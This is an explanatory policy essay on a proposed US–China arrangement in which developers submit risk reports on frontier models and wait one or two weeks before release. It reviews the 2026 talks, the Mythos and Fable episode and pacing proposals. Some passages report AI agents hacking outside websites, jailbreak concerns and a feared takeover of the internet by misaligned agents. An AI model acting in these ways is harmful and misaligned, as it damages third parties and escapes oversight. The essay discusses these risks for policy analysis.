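# A shared security review before the release of frontier AI models in the United States and China

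## What is a shared review before release, and why is it being discussed?

A shared review before release is an arrangement under which AI companies in the United States and China would report the dangers of each new frontier model to one institution in each country, then delay release for a week or two while both institutions read the report and comment. Suppose a company in California finishes a model at the end of February. Its staff have tested whether the model can break into computer networks or help someone make a biological weapon, and have written up the results and the safeguards they built. On 1 March the company sends this report to the institutions in Washington and Beijing, where specialists read it, ask questions and send comments. The company considers the comments, fixes what it thinks needs fixing, and releases the model by 15 March. A company in Hangzhou with a new model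 would send its report to the same two institutions and follow the same process.

No government, company or named author appears to have published a plan for a US–China window of this length, so the example is a sketch of a possible design. But American and Chinese officials discussed AI risks through much of 2026, and in November the US Treasury secretary said he expected the two sides to compare how they test models before release. A shared review would extend those talks from testing in general to particular models.

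A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, and a developer (or lab) is a company that trains such models. Release means making a model available outside the developer. The developer may offer the model to a few chosen customers or the general public, or publish its numerical parameters as open weights, which anyone can copy and alter. Internal deployment is a developer's in-house use of its own models, either before release or without ever releasing them. The document in the example is a risk report, a developer's written account of a model's dangerous capabilities, its safeguards and the tests behind both. Those tests, called dangerous-capability evaluations, measure whether a model can help with serious harm or act outside its instructions. The review window is the fixed period between handing over the report and releasing the model, and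 the receiving body is the institution in each country that gets the report.

The review window matters much more for open weights than for a model that customers use through the developer's servers. The developer can tighten safeguards on a hosted model or withdraw it after release. Nobody can recall open weights, so reviewers' comments can only make a difference before the window closes.

### What a review is not

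Under a licensing system, a regulator must approve a product before it can go on the market. In the review described here, the receiving bodies only comment, and the developer decides what to do when the review period ends. This distinction is harder to maintain in practice. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a briefing on the agencies that would have to run US–China talks on AI safety, some people in American politics already see voluntary review by their own government as the start of de facto licensing. They worry even though CAISI, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests models only under voluntary agreements and has no power to stop a release. Adding a reviewer in Beijing would do little to reassure them. A developer that releases a model over a government's written objection also takes a risk, even if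 the release is legal.

A pause in training is a much bigger step than a review window because it stops work on more capable models. Under a review window, the developer can keep training its next model and using the finished one in-house before release. The two are easy to confuse because many people called for slower AI development in 2026. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, published an essay on 12 September asking for a slowdown on safety grounds. Later that month, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that his company had slowed its own development before and would do so again, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). Both men were talking about the pace of development, which a two-week wait before each release would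 barely affect.

A shared review before release examines a model that has not yet hurt anyone, while an incident channel is for use after something has gone wrong. In the summer of 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out online tasks autonomously) from OpenAI hacked into outside websites. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked what would happen if such agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, since it is unclear how one government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. A hotline might help with that. It needs officials who can answer at any hour and speak for their government, whereas a review needs specialists with days to read.

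In domestic testing, one government examines models from developers under its own jurisdiction and keeps the findings. A US executive order of June 2026 invites developers to give American agencies up to 30 days of access before release. The White House also has an accord with large technology companies on their internal controls. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported after a meeting on 3 December that the companies had agreed to have an internal team and an external auditor monitoring model safety by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors are part of an American arrangement, and the published milestones give no Chinese institution a role in it. Domestic testing could still reduce the work of a shared review, since a developer that has just tested a model for its own government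 already has most of the material for a risk report.

### Mythos and Fable, April to July 2026

Interest in joint safeguards rose sharply after Anthropic's models caused trouble between April and July 2026. On 7 April, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that the company would not release it to the public. Instead, through Project Glasswing, the company gave access to a group of organisations so they could find and repair weaknesses in their own systems before attackers with similar tools could exploit them. The project later grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries. None of the organisations was Chinese. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that a Chinese think tank asked for access to Mythos and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,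 refused.

On 9 June Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards meant to block sensitive questions about cybersecurity and biology. On 12 June the US government restricted foreign access to both Fable and Mythos, and Anthropic withdrew Fable from public use. The government issued the order under the Export Administration Regulations, the American rules on which goods and technologies may go abroad. According to the Asia Society briefing, the stated worry was that foreign adversaries or non-state groups could "jailbreak" Fable, which means using prompts to get around its safeguards. By mid-July the government had lifted the controls on Fable 5 but still limited the more capable Mythos 5 to approved users in the United States.

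If Anthropic had submitted a risk report on 9 June and waited a fortnight, the government could have raised its objection before any customer had come to rely on the model. The report should have covered how well the safeguards stood up to jailbreaking, and the government took only three days to object. But early access does not guarantee an early decision. Anthropic was among the developers that had already agreed to let CAISI evaluate their models, and the order still came after the release. The timing of a review also depends on what counts as a release. Project Glasswing had already released Mythos to selected customers, so a window that covered only public launches would have opened two months after the first outside organisations began using it.

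MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, call the April announcement the turning point for the effort to restart US–China talks on AI risk. Organisations in both countries run much of the same software, so a tool that finds hidden flaws in it is a problem for all of them. One company decided who could use the tool for defence, and it chose no institution in China. The two countries also had a common enemy in nonstate actors. After Trump met Xi in May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent talked about a protocol of best practices "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". The June order then gave users in other countries a reason to doubt the supply of American models. The Asia Society's analysts think it may have pushed foreign companies and governments to look at Chinese open models, which no American order can switch off.

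The episode also somewhat hurt the prospects for a shared review. MacCarthy and Schonander call it a setback to stable AI governance in the United States, and they cite the industry analyst Paul Triolo, who says that giving Chinese institutions access to the latest American models has become "politically radioactive". They would keep such access off the agenda entirely. One attraction of sharing reports is that a reader in Beijing could learn that a model finds a certain class of flaw, and start checking Chinese systems for it, without being able to run the model. It is unclear whether an American government would see this as generous or reckless, because a good description of what a model can attack also helps attackers.

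### From Geneva to Beijing

The two governments first held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and the meeting is now mostly an example of what to avoid. MacCarthy and Schonander say the United States sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign-policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade. The Asia Society's analysts agree about the Chinese side, which they say was led by the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania. But they describe the American team as generalist diplomats and National Security Council staff who had neither the technical capacity to judge frontier models nor authority over them. By either account, nobody in the room could have done much with a risk report. The channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington.

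Later in 2024, then-President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. As of mid-2026, the Asia Society still counted this as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither leader made his own restraint depend on the other's, and the diplomats negotiated the timing and setting of the announcement. Each side only announced what it already meant to do. A review window could not work this way, because it would require each country's developers to send documents abroad and wait for answers.

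Donald Trump and Xi discussed the subject again in Beijing in mid-May 2026. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that they had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The US government issued no matching statement, and Lim and Kok write that the leaders discussed the dialogue in May without formalising it. The accounts may differ only in wording, but the same difference arose again in November, when it mattered more.

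### The September agreement

On 20 September Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent told reporters that the two countries now had an AI dialogue, that it might meet again in about two months, and that the United States had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. China's commerce ministry counted this meeting as the first AI dialogue, which makes sense only if the earlier Geneva talks are left out. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) noted that the talks took place within consultations on trade. Bessent leads the AI talks because he already led the trade talks, though his department has little experience with AI. The arrangement also means that whatever happens with tariffs and chips can affect the AI talks.

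Trump gave the project little public help. On the morning of his summit with Xi in Washington, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", said China felt the same, and named the Department of Justice as America's guardrail. Hours later, standing beside him, Xi talked about keeping AI under human control. Even so, the written outcome was more definite than anything before it. The Chinese foreign ministry announced that the leaders had agreed to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and to set up a China–US AI Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the White House described the outcome in similar terms but called the forum, which is due to meet by November, the Super Intelligence Dialogue, because the Trump administration prefers "super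 intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

Both governments have put the incident channel in writing, but what counts as an incident is still open. Stephen Wu, an investor, asked in comments to the news agency AFP whether the word covers a stolen model, a break-in carried out with AI or a market crash, and who would staff each end of the channel. In mid-November, public statements still did not specify who would staff it or what should follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

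Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University still sees promise in an incident channel. He told Lim and Kok that the two sides would not need to trust each other first, only to admit that they share weak points. He added that named contacts and an agreed way of classifying incidents could help clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis. The history of US–China hotlines is less encouraging. In 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, thinks the channel is well within reach and mainly doubts whether anyone will use it properly. He also notes that it does not include private companies. That may be acceptable for an incident channel, but a review before release has to include developers because they write the reports and hold back the models.

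### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent raised testing before release in official remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November. Previewing the next Trump–Xi meeting, he said he also expected the two countries to compare their best methods for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. He said the two sides had already agreed on the incident channel, whereas the exchange of testing practices was an American expectation.

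Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had issued new rules against renting out advanced chips to Chinese users remotely, and Beijing was threatening countermeasures. The Chinese account of the meeting promised greater cooperation on AI in general terms, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough in it. Washington had not yet published its own account. Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI always under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which drew on the state news agency Xinhua.

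The American side made the bolder claims, in spoken remarks. Back at the White House on 20 November, Trump told reporters that the technology might be "too super" and that he and Xi would do "some joint guardrails, the two of us". He had dismissed guardrails eight weeks earlier. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would be, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply. On the same day, Bessent told the television channel CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without human involvement. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he also said in the interview that American labs had to keep their lead as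 the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

The military understanding appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted at the end of the month. Xi's published remarks about human control are consistent with it, so there is little reason to think that Bessent made it up. So far, it resembles the Lima statement but has no written text. It also covers only how armies use AI, so a company could comply with it fully and still release any model it liked.

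The two sides confirmed 27 November for the next round of the AI dialogue and would again prepare for it through the trade channel, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Chinese-language news report. After Shenzhen, Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Testing practices and reports on particular models

None of the agreements announced through Shenzhen requires a developer in either country to hold back a model or share any information about one with the other country. The closest thing to a shared review is the exchange of testing practices that Bessent expected, but even a thorough exchange would fall well short of one.

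In an exchange of practices, American specialists might explain how they test whether a model can find unknown flaws in software: which programs they give it, how many attempts it gets, whether they switch off its safeguards, and what they count as a success. Their Chinese counterparts could copy every detail without learning anything about any American model. A full exchange of methods in March 2026 would have given Beijing no notice of Mythos in April. From a risk report, the Chinese specialists would instead learn that a named model, due out on a given date, found serious flaws in a certain share of those programs, and that its safeguards stopped some proportion of attempts to misuse it. A government can use that information to warn its banks, and also to work out how far ahead a rival is.

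MacCarthy and Schonander want the talks to stick to testing methods, at least for now. They propose a short list of risks that specialists can treat as technical problems, such as cyberattacks, chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and faulty output that could bring down critical infrastructure. Each side would show the other how it tests for these risks, including by red teaming, in which testers play the attacker. Neither would change its conduct in return for a concession. They think the talks might eventually cover restrictions on release, but only after a gradual process has restored a minimum of trust.

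There is a good practical argument for starting with test methods, because a risk report is nearly useless to a reader who does not understand the tests behind it. If a Chinese specialist has never seen how an American lab measures help with biological weapons, she can learn very little from a score on that measure. But the record since Geneva gives no grounds for confidence that the rest of a shared review will follow by itself. One channel has already lapsed, and the Asia Society's analysts argue that when leaders endorse talks without agencies able to evaluate models and carry out decisions, they get a channel but not a working process. Comparing methods is also comfortable for officials, who can do it for years without naming a company or setting a date.

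Some people would like the agenda to move sooner. Three days before the date set for the November round, the Chinese business outlet Caixin published an opinion piece by Gilad Abiri, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What should the US–China AI dialogue discuss next?", 2026). Abiri proposed that the dialogue discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

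## Who has proposed what, and how do the proposals differ?

A wait of one or two weeks in both countries would be one way to implement Abiri's proposal. Nobody seems to have suggested this, at least in English, so the length is a design choice. The closest guides to the length are debates in the United States about how much time the US government should get to review a model.

Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier, who write on AI policy, suggested that labs give CAISI any model with materially new capabilities a few weeks before releasing it to the public. The James Madison Institute, a think tank in Florida, supports the idea because the government could use the time to find threats and coordinate a response without new powers. Arvind Krishna, the chief executive of IBM, wants reviews to take "a few days or a few weeks" and fears that a bloated bureaucracy would hurt America's chances in the AI race.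 *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington*, a newsletter article that quotes him, calls for Congress to set the timelines in law and protect trade secrets.

Outside testers have already worked to deadlines like these. In 2024 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, had 12 days with OpenAI's o1-mini and six with o1-preview, according to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. Testing ended three days before launch. Unlike METR, which could run the models, a receiving body would have only the developer's report, so it would need less time but couldn't check a surprising result itself. One or two weeks looks long enough to read a report and question its writers, but too short to repeat all their tests.

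A shared review might not add to the wait before release. An American developer that gave its own government the full 30 days of access under the June executive order could send its report to both countries on day 16 and still release on day 30.

### From comparing notes to mutual limits

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) ask the least of the two governments. In *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, written before the May summit, they said a dialogue should build a common understanding of AI's risks, not negotiate specific outcomes. They think the United States has a selfish interest in Chinese safety. They cite the academics S. Alex Yang and Angela Huyue Zhang, who warn that a cyberattack on China's factories could hurt the world economy about as much as the COVID pandemic did. They also cite an evaluation in which the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refused requests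 for help making bioweapons less reliably than American models did.

MacCarthy and Schonander's July plan includes an exchange of testing methods. Specialists would also share ways to reduce the risks they find, such as techniques for keeping a model inside a safe environment. Either side could contact the other between meetings if something urgent came up. But MacCarthy and Schonander rule out a binding treaty and even shared norms as goals. They also reject trades, such as better chips for China in return for limits on its open models. Under the plan, China's proposed world AI cooperation organisation would have to proceed separately, if at all.

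The framework comes from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who calls it "parallel" discussion and action. For example, Washington might decide that a ten-day wait before release is sensible and require one. Beijing would hear the reasoning and might do the same. Neither government adopts its rule in exchange for the other's, so neither has to drop its own if the other breaks a rule.

Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, goes further. MacCarthy and Schonander quote him as saying the talks should aim for safety agreements that would put some constraints on Chinese AI development and "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities". He also wants tighter export controls to keep the American lead as large as possible. He thinks the United States can pursue both policies at once, while keeping export controls out of the safety talks.

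Triolo has proposed a "crisis management mechanism", in which the governments would draw red lines around AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, autonomous military escalation, model theft and use by third parties. MacCarthy and Schonander think this is too ambitious for the next phase. The mechanism wouldn't require anyone to examine a model before release, though agreed red lines on cyberattacks and biology would help reviewers decide what to look for in a risk report.

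The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, is closer to MacCarthy and Schonander. Before the September talks, it urged both countries to share their worries about humans losing control of frontier models, and told readers not to expect a treaty. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends that the two governments use the dialogue to write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways to verify compliance. It says this would create "option value", meaning that a president who later decided to seek a deal would already have some of the tools. The institute was responding in part to a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination.

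Others would start bargaining now. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a blog post written before Xi's visit to Washington, proposes a deal that limits how many gigawatts of data centres each country may add. It argues that the next step in the race depends on adding huge amounts of computing capacity, so even a crude cap would delay that step considerably. *The scramble getting in position to pace the frontier*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, sketches how a president might reach such a deal in an emergency. It assumes that the government won't have years to build a technical bureaucracy first and will have to work with whatever expertise and verification plans exist at the time.

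### What Anthropic and OpenAI proposed in the autumn

The industry proposals mostly address how fast models improve, and release is secondary. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) defined pacing as giving companies enough time to make their models safe and outside evaluators enough time to confirm it, without halting training. Amodei's plan had three steps: evaluators embedded in the companies, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt by democratic governments to coordinate with authoritarian ones. For the last step, he suggested a speed limit on AI systems that improve AI. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), he compared this limit to the SALT treaties, which capped American and Soviet nuclear missiles, and thought it barely possible.

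*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) sets out five principles for American legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier in general. The testing principle is the closest to a review before release, but much stricter. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models, and the government could block a release, a deployment or a training run if it found the risk unacceptable.

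The waiting period is part of the principle on self-improvement. AI companies already use their models to write code and do other routine research. Amodei fears "full" recursive self-improvement, in which a model develops its successor, the successor develops the next one, and humans no longer take part or understand what is happening. He doesn't think current models can do this, but he thinks they may be able to soon. According to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), a Chinese-language report on the essay, he proposes a law that would forbid developers to use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones for an initial period of 60 to 90 days. A regulator could extend the period. Researchers would use the time to study the new model and strengthen its safeguards before developers used it in the next round of development.

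Anthropic has adopted a shorter version for itself. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. The company calls this an experiment and may lengthen the period. Safety research is exempt, so once Anthropic has established that a model is safe, it can use it immediately for work on cybersecurity or on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend.

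**Anthropic's 14-day rule delays the use of a new model to develop a more capable successor, but it doesn't delay release.** The rule is easy to confuse with the shared review in this design, which also lasts 14 days. Suppose Anthropic finishes training a model on 1 March. Under its own rule, it couldn't use the model to develop a more capable successor until 15 March, but it could sell access on 2 March. Under a shared review that began on 1 March, it could use the model on the successor immediately, but it couldn't sell access until 15 March. A company could delay both activities by adopting both the rule and the review.

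The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks the rule's 14-day wait is absurdly short. He had already compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he now thinks slowing to 85 would have been a fairer comparison. Even if six more generations of Claude lie between the take-off of self-improvement and a critical level of capability, which he considers an optimistic assumption, the waits would total only 12 weeks. Amodei argues that two weeks is enough to prevent the tightest loop, in which a model starts improving its successor as soon as its own training ends. That is probably true, but the benefit is modest if the next loop can start on day 15.

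Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on a programmer's blog, makes the better objection for anyone designing a review window: outsiders can't see whether Anthropic keeps to the rule, because the company decides which work counts as capabilities research and which as safety. Outsiders also can't verify that it delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, because they never saw the original schedule. Embedded evaluators might eventually solve this. A release date is much easier to check, because customers notice when a new model goes on sale.

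Choosing which models to cover could cause as much trouble as the number of days. David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, attacked sample legislation that he said Anthropic had circulated in Congress. By his account, it counts a model as frontier if its training took 10^25 arithmetic operations, while today's frontier models take around 10^27. California and New York set their thresholds at 10^26. He fears that the low figure would burden small companies that only adapt an open model. A shared review would have the same problem, since a threshold at one per cent of the frontier could overwhelm both receiving bodies with reports on ordinary models.

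OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different kind of limit on 22 November. He wants developers to measure progress with perplexity, a standard score of how well a model predicts text. In logarithmic form, it is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each successive piece of a text, so lower is better and perfect prediction would score zero. InfoQ reports that on OpenAI's own measure GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and later models less than 0.8. Pachocki says that with a model at around 0.76, researchers began to see a run of solutions to open mathematical problems. He thinks similar breakthroughs in AI training methods could start as early as 2027.

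Under his plan, developers would agree on a threshold and promise not to train past it until monitoring and safety reached specified milestones. One milestone might be a better way to monitor models than reading their written chains of reasoning. On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took the same general approach, calling for a ceiling on AI capabilities that would rise as safety improved.

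A common perplexity score would let companies compare models without describing every dangerous capability. But they would have to use the same test text and keep it out of their training data, or the scores would mean little. Perplexity also does not show whether a model's safeguards work. Two models with the same score could present very different risks, so a receiving body would still need the risk report.

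### The proposals side by side

| Proposal | What is delayed | Who reviews | What is shared | For how long | Binding? | China included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared review before release (possible design) | Release | One body in each country, which can only comment | A risk report on each model | One or two weeks | The wait would be; the comments would not | Yes |
| MacCarthy and Schonander, using Sheehan's parallel approach | Nothing at first | Nobody; specialists compare methods | Ways to test for risks and reduce them | Ongoing | No | Yes |
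| Triolo's crisis mechanism | Nothing | Not specified | Agreed red lines | Ongoing | Not specified | Yes |
| McGuire's mutual constraints | Some AI development | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Yes, by agreement | Yes |
| IFP's joint guidelines | Nothing at first | Not specified | Guidelines and ways to verify compliance | Ongoing | Not at first | Yes |
| Continuations' power cap | New data centres | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Yes, by agreement | Yes |
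| Ball and Frazier's early access | Release, in effect | CAISI | The model itself | A few weeks | No | No |
| Amodei's legal waiting period | Use of a new model to improve future ones | A regulator, which may extend the wait | Not specified | 60 to 90 days at first | Yes, by US law | No |
| Anthropic's 14-day rule | Use of a new model to improve future ones | No outside approval needed | Changes to the rule | 14 days | No, self-imposed | No |
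| Pachocki's capability limits | Training past an agreed threshold | Not specified | Scores on a common measure | Until safety milestones are met | By promise between companies | Not specified |

None of the related proposals both delays a model's release and provides for a Chinese reader. The proposals that delay something for a stated number of days or weeks are all American. Most of the proposals that include China would not hold back a model.

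### Does exchange have to come before restraint?

MacCarthy and Schonander want trust before any restrictions on release. George Chen of The Asia Group, an advisory firm, takes a similar view of the talks in general, telling Lim and Kok that "the substance will come only after mutual trust is built". The two countries have little trust to start from. On 8 September, less than two weeks before Bessent met He Lifeng, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of campaigns to copy American models through distillation, probably with their government's awareness. China called the charge groundless. If each country's restraint depended on the other's good behaviour, an accusation like this could end the arrangement within days. Parallel action would survive it, because each country would only be doing what it already thought wise.

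But parallel action works badly where competition is the reason for not acting. A developer may be willing to wait two weeks if its rivals wait too, but unwilling to wait alone. Learning about good testing methods won't change its mind, because it needs some assurance that its rivals will wait too. MacCarthy and Schonander exclude this sort of conditional promise.

If Amodei is right, time is also short. In September he worried that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. If the US–China dialogue met every two months, as Bessent suggested after the September talks, it would have three to six more meetings to build trust before then. Amodei's estimate may well be wrong, but it explains why some people would rather negotiate now.

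The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first SALT agreements in 1972 without trusting each other, and each could count the other's missile launchers from space. So rivals can agree on restraint before they trust each other, provided that they can detect cheating and that the cheater wouldn't gain much. Amodei stresses in his plan that compliance is difficult to verify. His main objection to a pause, that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, seems to assume that China would carry on while America stopped. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a newsletter commentary, asks him to say whether he would want a pause that included all the relevant parties.

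By these tests, a short delay to release is one of the easier limits to negotiate. Both receiving bodies would know when a report arrived, and everyone would know when the model went on sale. A cheater would gain two weeks of business and be caught immediately. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports Amodei's claim that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Fourteen days is between four and eight per cent of that lead, and the actual loss would be smaller because the developer could keep doing research during the review. A 90-day ban on using a new model for research is a quarter to a half of the lead. The actual loss would again be smaller, since older models could continue the work, but a government would be much less likely to accept the ban without proof that the other side was complying. Amodei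 says that any slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

Sending the risk report to the other country is the hard part of this arrangement. MacCarthy and Schonander are right that officials should compare testing methods before they try anything more sensitive. But a report on a named model is far more sensitive than a two-week wait, so the usual order of exchanging information first and agreeing to restraint later may need to be reversed here.

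Governments already restrict releases without a bilateral deal. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, describes American export controls as de facto licensing and says China is moving towards keeping its most capable models closed. Each country could start by requiring a two-week wait while its own specialists read the report. That would fit Sheehan's parallel approach and give both sides practice with the same timetable. They could then compare methods and exchange short summaries before either sent a full report abroad. Until they exchanged full reports, neither country's specialists would have a chance to comment on the other country's models before release.

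## What would happen during the one or two weeks?

Even if the two countries agreed to exchange full reports, they would still have to settle which models need a review, what a report contains, whether reviewers may use the model themselves, and what happens if they find something alarming on the last day. The steps, dates and thresholds below are one possible design, but the evidence on what reviewers can find in a week or two comes from actual tests, most of them British.

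### Which models would need a review

A developer needs to be able to tell well before release whether its model needs a review. In its first year, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had to decide which models to test and picked those likely to match or beat the best of the time. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* suggests training compute as a rough guide, because models trained with more computation tend to be more capable. Compute works well as an early warning because a developer knows the figure long before it has any test results, but it is a poor trigger on its own because it doesn't measure danger.

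Developers' own danger thresholds are also too vague to determine which models should be reported. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' policies for managing catastrophic risks. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and the thresholds often relied on words like "severe" without defining them in measurable terms. If reporting depended on thresholds like these, two companies could build equally dangerous models and only one would file a report.

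A better trigger would use common tests. For example, a model might need a review if, with its safeguards switched off, it came within ten per cent of the best released model on any agreed test of hacking, biology or autonomous action. The ten per cent figure is arbitrary. The rule would also have to fix how much computing power the model gets during the tests. AISI found that raising this limit changes the measured capability, so a developer could keep a model under the threshold by testing it with little computing power.

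An update to a model that has already been reviewed should need a new review only if it is clearly more dangerous. Version numbers don't show how much more dangerous an update is. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved every run they completed of Zero Energy, AISI's simulation of a well-defended company network, but the newer model was much faster and cheaper. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. The rule for updates should therefore cover time and cost as well as success.

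### From notice to release

Suppose the opening example takes place in 2027, when 1 March is a Monday. A week before that date, the Californian company tells both receiving bodies that a report is coming, when it hopes to release the model, and whether it will publish the weights. The bodies use that week to find specialists and translators.

The one or two weeks begin when the full report arrives, so the company chooses the starting date and has no reason to send half-finished work. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, warns of a similar problem with incident reports, which are premature and unreliable when a deadline assumes that the company has already finished its analysis.

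| Date | 7-day version | 14-day version |
|---|---|---|
| Mon 22 February | Developer gives notice | Developer gives notice |
| Mon 1 March (day 0) | Report reaches both bodies | Report reaches both bodies |
| Tue 2 March (day 1) | Reviewers check for gaps and send questions | Reviewers check for gaps and send questions |
| Wed 3 March (day 2) | Developer answers | Developer answers and agrees a test plan with the reviewers |
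| Thu 4 March (day 3) | Reviewers send draft comments; developer corrects factual errors | Supervised tests begin, if the reviewers want them |
| Fri 5 March (day 4) | Reviewers send final comments | Tests continue |
| Sat 6 and Sun 7 March (days 5–6) | Developer makes changes | Automated tests run through the weekend and end on Sunday night |
| Mon 8 March (day 7) | Developer replies to the comments and releases the model | Reviewers send draft comments and any remaining questions |
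| Tue 9 March (day 8) | | Developer answers and corrects factual errors |
| Wed 10 March (day 9) | | Reviewers send final comments |
| Thu 11 to Sun 14 March (days 10–13) | | Developer makes changes and checks that they work |
| Mon 15 March (day 14) | | Developer replies to the comments and releases the model |

The seven-day version allows time for one round of questions but no testing. Each round takes about a day because of the time difference. A question sent from Beijing at 5 p.m. reaches California at 1 a.m., and an answer sent from California at 5 p.m. reaches Beijing at 9 the next morning. A vague first answer would use up much of the week.

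The developer sees draft comments because reviewers working this fast will misread things. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) similarly recommends giving audited AI companies a structured chance to correct factual errors, without undue influence over the conclusions. Reviewers who find something urgent, such as a way to make the model write working attack code for anyone who asks, should tell the developer the same day instead of saving it for the comments.

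In its reply, the developer would list the changes it had made and give its reasons for rejecting any comments. A weekend is enough time to tighten a filter or restrict the first release to fewer customers, and four days might be enough to test the new filter too. Neither is long enough to retrain a model. If the developer did train it further, the reviewers' comments would apply to an earlier version of the model. One sensible rule would let the developer change safeguards freely during the window but require a new report after any further training that raised a test score.

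Public holidays could leave too little time for the review. China's National Day holiday begins on 1 October and lasts about a week, so a seven-day window opening that day could close before anyone in Beijing was back at work. An American body would have the same problem at Christmas. The simplest fix is to count five or ten days when both bodies are open. The wait would then occasionally run to three weeks, and developers would probably learn to avoid those dates.

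### What the risk report would contain

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts the information that outside evaluators might need into four groups: training data, the set-up in which customers will use the model, the developer's own tests, and safeguards. The report for a shared review would also need the release plan and any outside testers' findings. The developer would prepare a full copy for its own government and a redacted copy for the other.

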